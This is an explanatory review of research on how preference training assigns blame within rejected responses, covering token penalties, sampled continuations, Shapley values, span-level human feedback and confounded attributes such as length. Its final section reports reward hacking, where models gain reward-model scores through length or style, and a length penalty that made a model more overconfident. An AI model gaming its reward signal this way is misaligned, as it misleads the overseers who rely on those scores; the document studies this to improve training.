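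The explanation lies in where a penalty sends the lost probability. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of token $v$ at some point in the response, and let $y$ be the token the model chose. In Zhu and colleagues' objective, a penalty changes the scores of the possible tokens in proportion to

$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) \ \text{ for the chosen token}, \qquad +\pi_v\,\pi_y \ \text{ for every other token } v.$$

Suppose the Cusco answer has reached the words "Your fitness will", and the model gives "protect" a probability of 0.5, "help" 0.3, "not" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. It writes "protect" and gets a penalty. The push is −0.25 on "protect", +0.15 on "help", +0.075 on "not" and +0.025 shared among the other tokens. Reinforcing a token pushes it up and every alternative down, including equally good ones.

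So a penalty shifts the model toward the other options that already had high probability. This works well if the next most likely option is right, as it often is for a capable model solving mathematics problems. But in the Cusco example, the other false wording gains twice as much probability as the true one.

The formula also shows why a uniform penalty affects some tokens more than others. If the model chose a token with a probability of 0.99, the push on it is only −0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the push on "protect". Much of the sound text in a response consists of such predictable tokens, so the penalty has little direct effect on it. Unfortunately, the penalty also has little direct effect on a false claim that the model makes with great confidence.

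These results are consistent with those on displacement. Deng and colleagues also found that penalties helped overall, and a penalty can help on average while harming particular correct answers. But the results count against the idea that a model can't learn from a rejection unless the fault is located first.

Two other experiments show how much useful reasoning a wrong response can contain. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved a great deal, though by 5 to 10% less than when it imitated the same number of solutions with right answers. Most of the reasoning in the wrong solutions must have been worth learning, and penalizing every token equally discourages all of it.

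Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were more useful as negative examples than implausible ones. Training on right answers alone did little to make the plausible mistakes less likely. This is compatible with the finding that nearly correct solutions do the most damage, because a wrong multiple-choice answer doesn't include sound reasoning that would be penalized too. Being close to the right answer makes a negative example both more informative and riskier to use. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) proposes training a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions for use as negative examples.

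### Sampled continuations

Developers can also try to work out which tokens are to blame without asking anyone. The most direct way is to restart the response from the middle and compare how the continuations turn out. Zhang describes VinePPO, which does this in place of PPO's second network. It has the model finish the response several times from each of many points, then compares the average scores to find where they change.

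If 80% of continuations that start just before a sentence succeed, but only 5% of those that start just after it do, the solution probably went wrong in that sentence. VinePPO beat PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

The drawback is the number of extra responses required. Ten continuations from each token of the 700-token Cusco answer would add 7,000, and ten from each of ten sentences would still add 100. A reward model could judge them in place of the traveler, and the estimates would then show which sentences lowered the reward model's score.

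Zhang also warns that feeding the text back into the model may not restore its exact original state. Small numerical differences can change the continuations, so an apparent effect of a token may be noise. Repeating the restart under identical conditions shows how large such differences are.

### Shapley values

Removing part of a response and scoring what is left takes less computation. SPRO, another method in Zhang's survey, removes one step of a solution at a time and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. Its developers report that it trains models 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO.

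But removing one part at a time misses faults that are each enough to cause a rejection. Suppose a reward model gives the sound advice in the Cusco answer 4 points and deducts 3 points if the answer contains the false claim, the sneer or both. The whole answer scores 1, and it still scores 1 if we remove only the false claim or only the sneer, because the remaining fault triggers the same deduction.

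Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, avoid the problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who produced it together. The idea is to build the response up one part at a time, note how much each part changes the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order. For $N$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

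where $S$ runs over all sets of parts that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with only those parts in place.

In the example, the advice raises the score by 4 points in every order. The false claim lowers the score by 3 points if it comes before the sneer, which happens in half of the orders, and otherwise has no effect. Its value is therefore −1.5, and so is the sneer's. The three values add up to the original score of 1, as Shapley values always do.

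A response with hundreds of tokens has too many sets of tokens to score them all. Cao and colleagues therefore use phrases or whole sentences as the parts of longer responses, and they approximate the values by grouping neighboring parts into blocks. During training, the model gets each part's value when it finishes that part, instead of one score at the end. They prove that this doesn't change which model is best according to the reward model, so it only affects how quickly training reaches that model.

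The experiments tested the method on controlling sentiment, summarizing text and following instructions. Models trained with it learned faster and reached higher reward scores than models trained the standard way. The method also beat an earlier one that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the reward model draws on each token. Those weights are never negative, so they can't show that part of a good response made it worse.

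These tasks are closer to human preference than the mathematics experiments because the scores come from the kind of reward model that developers train on human comparisons. But higher scores don't establish that people like the responses better. Cao and colleagues score a partial response by filling the missing parts with blank space, and a reward model may not have learned to score such text well. And if the reward model gives the Cusco answer a low score for its length when the traveler disliked its tone, the Shapley values will assign blame for the length instead of the tone.

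### Replaying a response with and without one judge's information

In many tasks, several programs each check a different aspect of a response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents MRTPO, a method that uses what each program checks to decide which tokens to blame.

One of the tasks is turning questions into SQL database queries. One program checks that the response has the right format, another checks that the query runs, and a third checks that it returns the same result as a reference query. In one example, the model's query reads from a table named "telefone", which isn't in the database. The reference query uses a table named "phone". The response passes the first check and fails the other two.

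The method then works as follows:

1. Add to the prompt everything the three programs used: the required format, the database's error message and the reference query.
2. Feed the model its own response again and record, at each token, the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
3. Remove one piece of information, such as the error message, and repeat.
4. Measure how much the probabilities at each token changed.

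Removing the error message changes the predictions mostly at "telefone". Removing the reference query changes them mostly at the choice of column and the line that joins two tables. The model generates no new text, so this takes much less compute than sampling continuations.

Let $q_t$ be the size of the change at token $t$ and $\bar q$ its average over the response. Each program's advantage, its score relative to the group, gets a multiplier at each token:

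$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}.$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$. This gives a multiplier of 0.5 to a token with no change, 1 to a token with an average change, and 3 to a token with five times the average change. If the original penalty for a failed query was −0.58, it becomes −0.29 for the token with no change and −1.74 for the token with five times the average change. Every token still gets at least half of the original penalty.

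They compared this with GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that calculates a separate advantage for each program but spreads it evenly over the response. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion parameters | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions, 4 billion | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
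| Following instructions, 7 billion | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |

On a third task, calling software tools, the final gains over GDPO were between 0.1 and 1.6 points, but the smaller of the two models learned much faster. After ten training steps, it used the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% when trained with GDPO. Each step took 10 to 20% longer.

The best evidence in these experiments that it matters which tokens are blamed comes from another test, in which Zhai and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the tokens of each response. Accuracy on database queries fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's.

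They also checked whether the method targets the right part of a response, using instructions that concern a known part, such as an instruction to end with a certain phrase. When a response followed its instructions, the relevant parts made up about a tenth of the tokens and received about 30% of the total change. When a response broke them, the relevant parts received 18% of the change in one model and only 7% in the other, though this was still two to five times their share of the tokens. Some of the remaining change may also be well placed, because it often falls where missing text should have been. If the response should have opened with a quotation mark, for example, the change falls on its first token. This gives the method a way to handle omissions, which have no faulty passage to penalize.

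The method needs the judge's information in writing, such as the error message a query-checking program can supply. The traveler's thumbs-down comes with no text to add or remove. Zhai and colleagues also point out that the method can't trace a complaint about length to specific parts of a response, and they did not test it with language models as judges.

### Signals inside the model

Some methods use only the model's internal workings. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the model's attention weights to trace how information travels from a question through the tokens of a solution to its answer. They then give more credit or blame to the tokens that carry the most information.

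To test whether these tokens matter, they blocked 20% of the tokens in solutions to mathematics problems and had the model continue without them. Blocking the tokens that carried the most changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those that carried the least. This intervention measures how much the tokens influence the answer, but not which ones are at fault when it is wrong. Many of the important tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. A line break, for example, can be essential to how the model reaches its answer without being the reason the answer is wrong.

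Other signals use how unlikely each token is under the model, or how much the model's uncertainty falls after it. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that these signals can fail with LoRA, a popular way to save memory by training only a small add-on to a fixed model, because they then mostly reflect the original model. The weights they assign to tokens can become nearly equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. If so, an experiment that finds no advantage over equal weights may only have tested a broken signal. His alternative weights each token by how much the add-on changes the model's internal state there. In a small test on mathematics problems, it performed about as well as the methods he compared it with.

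Researchers also disagree about whether to penalize tokens unevenly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, train models that answer questions about images. In a favored response, they give more credit to tokens that depend on both the image and the question. In a disfavored response, they penalize every token equally so that none goes unpenalized. Deng and colleagues instead penalize tokens selectively. He, Li and colleagues' results don't settle this disagreement, because their method also scores whole responses differently from competing methods.

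### Whether the blamed text caused the rejection

Most of these experiments used verdicts that a program could check. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem has a real fault, so its rejection doesn't come from a rater's accidental click or mistaken belief. Razin and colleagues' safety experiment used a judge model and a reward model. SCAR comes closest to human preference, but it also used a reward model to judge responses. The success of training on penalties alone may therefore not carry over to thumbs-down data, where some rejected responses have nothing wrong with them.

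The methods also give different evidence about blame. Sampled continuations show how a piece of text affects the chance of success, if the restart is faithful. Shapley values show how it affects a reward model's score. Replaying a response shows where a judge's information changes the model's predictions. This is a reasonable clue to the fault, but it doesn't test what would happen if the text were different.

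A direct test of whether these methods identify the right words is still missing. A developer would rewrite only the passage that a method identifies as the problem, show the new version to people like those who rejected the original, and compare the result with rewriting some other passage. The reported training gains can't replace this test, because a method may help by protecting sound text or by speeding up learning even when it identifies the wrong words.

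A developer also can't always work out the answer from existing records. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which we can adapt to travelers. Suppose half of the travelers are doctors, but the records don't show which ones. The model has this information from another source, and it uses the technical name for altitude sickness only with doctors. Everyone accepts the model's responses.

Perhaps doctors would reject an answer without the technical name, while other travelers would accept either wording. In that case, using the name raises the average acceptance rate by 50 percentage points. Or perhaps other travelers would reject an answer with the name, while doctors would accept one without it. In that case, using the name lowers the rate by 50 points. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show whether the term deserves credit or blame. To find out, the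 developer would have to vary the wording within each group and collect new verdicts.

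## Experiments in which people mark the faulty passage

A developer can ask the rater to mark the faulty passage instead of trying to infer it from the verdict. Marks on particular passages of a response, often with reasons, are called span feedback. If the traveler had underlined the sentence about marathon runners, the developer would know which 25 of the 700 tokens had bothered her. Several research teams have collected span feedback and tested whether models learn more from it than from labels on whole responses.

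### Error types and reasoning steps

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small model to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Workers marked text in its answers that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that were false or that the passages didn't support. They also noted missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of fault. During reinforcement learning, the reward model for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text scored every clause, and the one for false or unsupported claims scored every sentence. The one for missing information scored the whole answer, because missing information has no location.

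The same workers also compared whole answers, and a second copy of the model was trained on those comparisons. On 200 test questions, people preferred the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the one trained on comparisons 24.5%, with ties in the other 45%. This modest advantage may not come entirely from showing where the errors were, because the marks also recorded what kind of fault each passage had.

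Another of their experiments tests the effect of location alone. An automatic toxicity scorer rated text written by GPT-2, either once at the end or after every sentence. In the second version, each sentence's score was the change in toxicity it caused. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed only in where they placed the same total. The average toxicity of the worst of four responses fell from 0.192 to 0.130 after training with a single score, and to 0.081 after training with sentence scores. Location therefore helped by itself, although no person marked anything in this experiment.

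Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label the steps of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step is right. They multiplied these chances to score the whole solution, giving an estimate of the chance that every step is right. They then used the reward model to choose among 100 solutions to each of more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. It chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

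Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large reward model labeled the same solutions in place of humans, either step by step or as a whole. Step labels worked better at every dataset size. The proposed reason is that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so learning where a solution first goes wrong is much more informative than learning only that it is wrong.

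Later results make step labels look less essential. A theorem by Jia and colleagues implies that total scores can provide enough information when the data have good coverage, and Fan and colleagues trained models to find wrong steps without step labels. Mathematics also suits marking, because a wrong solution usually has a first wrong step. Even so, Lightman and colleagues accepted only labelers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

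### Penalizing only the marked words

Translation offers much more span feedback, because professional translators mark errors in the output of competing systems for an annual contest. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) used about 59,000 of these translations to train two models with 602 million parameters each. The models learned to imitate the text before the first marked error and to avoid the marked errors. Training ignored any correct text after the first error, because a better model would not have reached that point.

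The penalty for an error depends on the probability $p$ that the model gives to the whole marked passage:

$$-|w| \log(1 - p),$$

where $w$ is larger for more serious errors. Treating the passage as a unit matters because some of its tokens may be fine. Suppose the right word is "adversity" and the model writes "disguise", which it produces as "dis" followed by "guise". After "dis", the token "guise" is a perfectly reasonable choice. Training can reduce the probability of the passage by making only "dis" less likely.

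The table gives scores from MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality in which lower scores are better. The data included human reference translations as well as the systems' output.

| Use of the data | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| Imitate every translation | 3.159 | 4.094 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by total errors | 3.564 | 4.063 |
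| Imitate only error-free translations | 2.950 | 4.004 |
| Penalize any translation with an error as a whole | 3.158 | 3.993 |
| Penalize the marked passages | 2.882 | 3.965 |

For German, penalizing the marked passages was significantly better than every alternative. For Chinese, penalizing whole translations did about as well. The whole-translation penalty may have been too weak for a fair comparison, because the formula has little effect when $p$ is close to zero. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a 40-token translation has a probability of about 0.0001, while a three-token error has a probability of 0.51.

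Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, using only the systems' translations. The German score improved from 3.573 to 3.488 when training skipped the marked errors instead of imitating them, to 3.325 when it penalized them, and to 2.944 when it also ignored everything after the first error. So for German, most of the benefit of knowing where the errors were came from no longer imitating the unmarked text after the first one. Ignoring that text made no clear difference for Chinese.

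People can also correct a faulty passage instead of only marking it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people fix the errors in about 1,400 image descriptions, producing pairs of texts that differ only where the original was wrong. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, 57.5% of the model's test responses contained a claim that didn't match the image, down from 65.1% for a version trained without the corrections. Giving the corrected passages five times as much weight as the rest reduced the rate to 55.5%, a difference of three responses out of 146. When two texts differ only at the fault, comparing them apparently gives training most of the information about where the fault is.

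### Rewriting one disliked passage at a time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) combined marking with automatic rewriting. The questions required long answers based on a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two responses to each question. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as that the passage was too wordy or factually wrong. They also chose the better response.

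The dataset contains 277 annotated responses, with an average of 4.7 disliked and 0.5 liked passages each. The marks are not very precise. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 passages, or roughly 80 words per passage, and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each, so many marks covered several sentences and several complaints.

The model then used this feedback to rewrite its response. It fixed one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and could change the surrounding text where necessary. This produced a sequence of versions, starting with the original response $a^0$, then $a^1$ with the first passage fixed, and ending with the final version $a^*$. Each adjacent pair became a training example in which the later version was labeled as preferred. The 277 responses produced 1,303 such pairs.

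CH-Wang and colleagues compared this method with several others. Four people made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' responses to 40 new questions, and an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions. The results are Elo scores, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
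| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit only ($a^0$, $a^1$) | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite ($a^0$, $a^*$) | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits ($a^i$, $a^{i+1}$) | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human evaluation, stepwise edits beat ordinary comparisons by 169 points, a win rate of about 73%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from a 51% to an 81% win rate, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. Each pair of models had only about 12 human comparisons. Under the automatic judge, the gap was 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291.

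Marking passages added little time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses when they marked passages and chose a winner, and 419 seconds when they only chose a winner. They presumably spent most of that time reading two long responses carefully. Wu and colleagues similarly report about six minutes per question for both kinds of feedback, but their workers marked and corrected one answer in the time it took to compare four.

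These figures apply to paid annotators, who have to read everything anyway. A traveler can skim a response and press thumbs-down in a second, so marking passages would add much more to her effort than to theirs. CH-Wang and colleagues suggested collecting marks from users but did not test the idea.

### What produced the improvement

The number of training pairs explains little of the advantage. When trained on a sample of 277 pairs from the stepwise edits, the same number the other methods used, the model scored 1620. That is 14 points below the version trained on all 1,303 pairs, a difference well within the margin of error.

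Separating the faults doesn't seem to explain it either. In the pairs of original and final responses, all the disliked passages change at once, with no indication of which change fixed which fault. This method scored 1612 with human judges, and with the automatic judge it scored slightly higher than the sample of stepwise edits. If locating each fault separately were the main benefit, these pairs should have worked noticeably worse.

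The results for first edits support the same conclusion. Each of these pairs also isolates one disliked passage, but the automatic judge scored this method at 1435, compared with 1602 for the same number of edits drawn from the whole sequence. First edits concentrate on the earliest marked passages, and their winning versions still contain all the later faults. Edits drawn from the whole sequence cover more of the response, and many of their winning versions are already much better than the original.

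Rewriting may matter more than marking, because a rewrite can be better than both responses in an ordinary comparison. The winner of such a comparison is only the better of two responses the model wrote, and it may also contain many passages people dislike. Training the model to imitate the final rewrites did not help by itself, so the improvement apparently depended on the contrast between the worse and better versions.

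Measuring how much the human marks contributed would require comparison rewrites in which the model criticizes its own response, receives marks on random passages, or receives the real marks without the reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues ran none of these tests, though they mention using the model's own feedback as future work and ask whether annotators could skip the reasons. The benefit could therefore come mostly from the model's ability to improve a text when asked.

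Only the models trained on edits were first trained to imitate the final rewrites, but this probably made little difference, since imitation alone barely changed the score. The edit methods also used a variant of DPO called APO-down, while ordinary comparisons used DPO itself. This seems fair, since the researchers chose whichever version did best on separate validation data for each method.

Training with DPO on stepwise edits sometimes collapsed, so they had good reason to try other versions. The two texts in such a pair are nearly identical, which is known to create a risk of likelihood displacement.

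It is also unclear whether the method would improve models much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter one. They may write better revisions, but they may also make fewer mistakes for annotators to find. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment in 2026. Researchers have since published larger sets of marked passages, but mainly to evaluate models or automatic judges, not to train models on the marks.

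### Disagreement about the faulty passage

Four annotators marked the same 100 items. Their agreement on which response was better had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each response wins about half the time, this corresponds to any two annotators agreeing on about 74% of items. Their agreement on the exact passages they marked and on their reasons was negligible.

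CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this does not mean the annotators disagreed. Nobody asked them to mark every fault, so an annotator might leave a passage unmarked but still accept a colleague's complaint about it. The researchers did not ask whether annotators accepted each other's marks. Other studies have asked this or used looser measures of agreement.

Exact agreement is a strict standard when annotators can mark passages of any length. In one example from *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), some annotators marked "In contrast to most prior work" as an unsupported claim, while others marked the whole sentence that starts with those words. In *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false passages in fake news, agreement was much higher when any overlap counted as a match. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but two workers agreed on whether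 a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time.

Some disagreement remains even under looser measures. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between people's marks was at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best evidence for CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation comes from studies in which people review each other's marks. In *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from four countries marked cultural and linguistic errors in model responses, such as a story that treated the scent of jasmine as peaceful, although many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits. A second native speaker then accepted 64% to 87% of the first speaker's marks, depending on country and language, so people evidently recognize many faults they didn't mark themselves.

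Reviewers can be too agreeable. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed error marks without being told where the marks came from. They deleted 21 to 25% of a colleague's marks and added new ones equal to more than half the original number. They deleted only 71 to 82% of the fake marks that the researchers had planted on randomly chosen words. If they missed a colleague's bad marks at the same rate, catching them all would have meant deleting about 30% of the colleague's marks. They also deleted about 10% of their own earlier marks, so some of the disagreement comes from translators being inconsistent.

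Some human marks are wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual check of 108 human marks, of which 49 were correct, 31 were incorrect, 17 were in the wrong category, and the rest were partly correct or undecidable. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks, and slightly over half of the marks that experts examined were on text with no error. The researchers suspected that annotators marked facts as false when they couldn't quickly find them in a long source text. Mistakes like these probably also explain part of the variation among CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, though the researchers treat that variation as information about the breadth of human preferences.

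Annotators may also agree so little because a rejection often has no single fault behind it. This partly follows from CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation. If annotators would accept many complaints they didn't make themselves, a typical response has more faults than any one person marks, and its rejection could depend on several of them together.

The marks also don't show which faults determined the annotators' choice. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in both responses before choosing between them, so they could dislike a passage without it affecting their choice.

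A developer could use the chains of rewrites to check whether a rejection had a single main target. The original annotator would compare each version of the losing response with the response that beat it, and the developer would record the step at which the verdict changed. The developer would have to vary the order of the edits, because otherwise the last of several necessary repairs would get all the credit. If fixing one particular passage usually reversed the verdict, wherever that fix came in the sequence, then that passage was the main target. There was no single main target if the verdict changed only after several repairs, whatever their order.

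## Experiments on which quality of a response was rejected

Even if the traveler underlines the sentence about marathon runners, the developer still has to choose how to repair it, and the wrong repair may leave the traveler just as annoyed. If the traveler objected to the error, the developer should rewrite the sentence to say that fitness offers no protection. If the objection was to the tone, the developer could make the wording more polite, and if it was to the length, the developer could delete the sentence.

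### Confounded attributes

Attributes that vary together in the data, like the false claim and the sneer in earlier examples, are confounded. Suppose truth adds $a$ points to the score of an altitude answer and civility adds $b$. In every pair that raters have compared so far, one answer is true and civil and the other is false and rude. Raters pick the first answer 88% of the time, so by the Bradley–Terry formula $a + b = 2$. The data fit any way of dividing those two points:

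| What raters care about | $a$ | $b$ | True and civil beats false and rude | False and civil beats false and rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only truth | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Only civility | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |

Collecting more pairs of the original kind would not help, because all three theories predict the same result for them. The last column shows what happens with a new pair in which both answers contain the false claim but only one has a sneering tone. Raters are inconsistent, so the developer needs to show this pair more than once, but about 19 comparisons are enough to tell 50% from 73%. If raters mind rudeness only when the answer is also wrong, the points for each quality can't just be added together, and the developer also needs pairs in which both answers are true.

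A reward model trained on the original pairs will give some score to a polite but false response. The data don't determine that score, so it may depend on whether rudeness or factual error is easier to detect. Rudeness shows in the wording, but spotting the error takes medical knowledge, so the reward model could end up scoring only tone.

### When verdicts reveal causes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when existing comparisons can show how people would judge responses they haven't seen. They treat the problem like a drug trial, with the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Just as we can't observe how a patient who took the drug would have done without it, we can't observe how a rater who saw a rude answer would have judged a polite one.

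Four conditions are enough to solve the problem:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the rater makes when she sees those texts.
- No hidden confounding: no unrecorded trait of the raters affects both which texts they see and what they prefer.
- Sufficiency: a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, captures everything about the texts that affects the choice.
- Overlap: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

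Let $L$ be 1 if the rater picks response $y$ over $y'$ and 0 if not. Let $z_x$, $z$ and $z'$ be the features of the prompt and the two responses. Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid z_x, z, z'].$$

The left side is the share of people who would pick $y$ if they saw this pair. The right side is the share who picked the first response in existing pairs with the same features, so the developer can use it to estimate the left side.

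The altitude comparisons above violate the overlap condition, since none of their answers is both false and civil. Hidden confounding is likely whenever users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model could wrongly learn that everyone likes jargon.

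They measured the effect of poor overlap with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses for qualities including truthfulness and following instructions. No people made the choices in this experiment. A formula picked the winner of each pair, giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. The reward model saw only the texts and the winners. The table shows how often it then predicted the winner of new pairs:

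| Correlation between the two qualities in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the correlation is negative | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes across the table, so a developer who tested the reward model only on data like its training data would miss most of the damage. The third column is realistic, because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. None of these correlations is perfect, so enough data would separate the two qualities.

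A second experiment tested hidden confounding. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters judged how helpful the responses to ordinary requests were, and others judged how harmless the responses to provocative prompts were. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and standard, and gave each reward model the standard to apply. When the standard always matched the type of prompt in training, all three designs scored just under 55% on mismatched cases. Mixing the combinations in training helped every design. Discouraging the reward model from relying on the type of prompt also helped, but could not make up for combinations that were entirely missing.

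They conclude that developers should deliberately collect varied data by having raters give reasons for their choices and compare pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, much as Mayo recommends testing each assumption separately. They did not try these proposals. Their sufficiency condition is also hard to meet, because nobody can list every feature that matters, and leaving one out can bias the estimates for the others.

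### Pairs that differ in one attribute

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to produce controlled pairs. For each question, the model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible, and the better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair. One such pair for the Cusco answer would differ only in whether the claim about fitness is true.

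The reward model also has to learn what to ignore. Rewriting an answer in another style is risky, because the content may change too. Srivastava and colleagues instead place two existing answers under an unrelated question, say about baking bread. Neither altitude answer would help a baker, so the pair counts as a tie. If the reward model gives them scores that differ by $\Delta$, training minimizes

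$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points. A reward model that still prefers the longer answer must be reacting to something other than how well it answers the question. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what that is.

The method improved accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 87.8% with it, compared with 81.2% after standard training and 82.5% with an earlier method for reducing such biases. Another test, reWordBench, alters the text in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant comments. The new method beat the earlier one on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Adding ties to the training data worked better than using the rewritten pairs alone.

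In a Bradley–Terry version of the same reward model, overall accuracy rose from 83.5% with the earlier method to 85.5%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

These experiments show that controlled pairs can make a reward model more robust, but they don't show which qualities the original raters objected to. A language model chose the attributes, so the method relies on that model's judgment of what should matter. If the traveler rejected the answer for its length and the language model didn't list length, training would teach the reward model to ignore her complaint. The ties could cause a similar problem with tone. A rude answer is just as rude when placed under a question about bread, but the tie label treats it and the polite answer as equally good.

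### Length bias

Length is the standard example of a confounded attribute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys how models get high scores without doing better work. It describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way, and reports a strong length bias in reward models that score individual reasoning steps.

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association among the 12 features measured. The study measured information crudely, by counting numbers and capitalized words, so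 some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for substance.

Controlled pairs show more clearly which quality was rejected, at least for reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

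The oldest reward model did no better than chance on answers of normal length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length, and apparently overcorrected.

One of these newer models still gave higher scores to longer responses on a broader test, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. A developer who saw only this correlation might strengthen the correction when it was already too strong. The two tests used different questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but only the controlled pairs hold correctness fixed.

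Penalizing length can also create a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, and cut its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

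A likely reason for the extra confidence is that hedging makes a response longer and reward models give hedged responses lower scores. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

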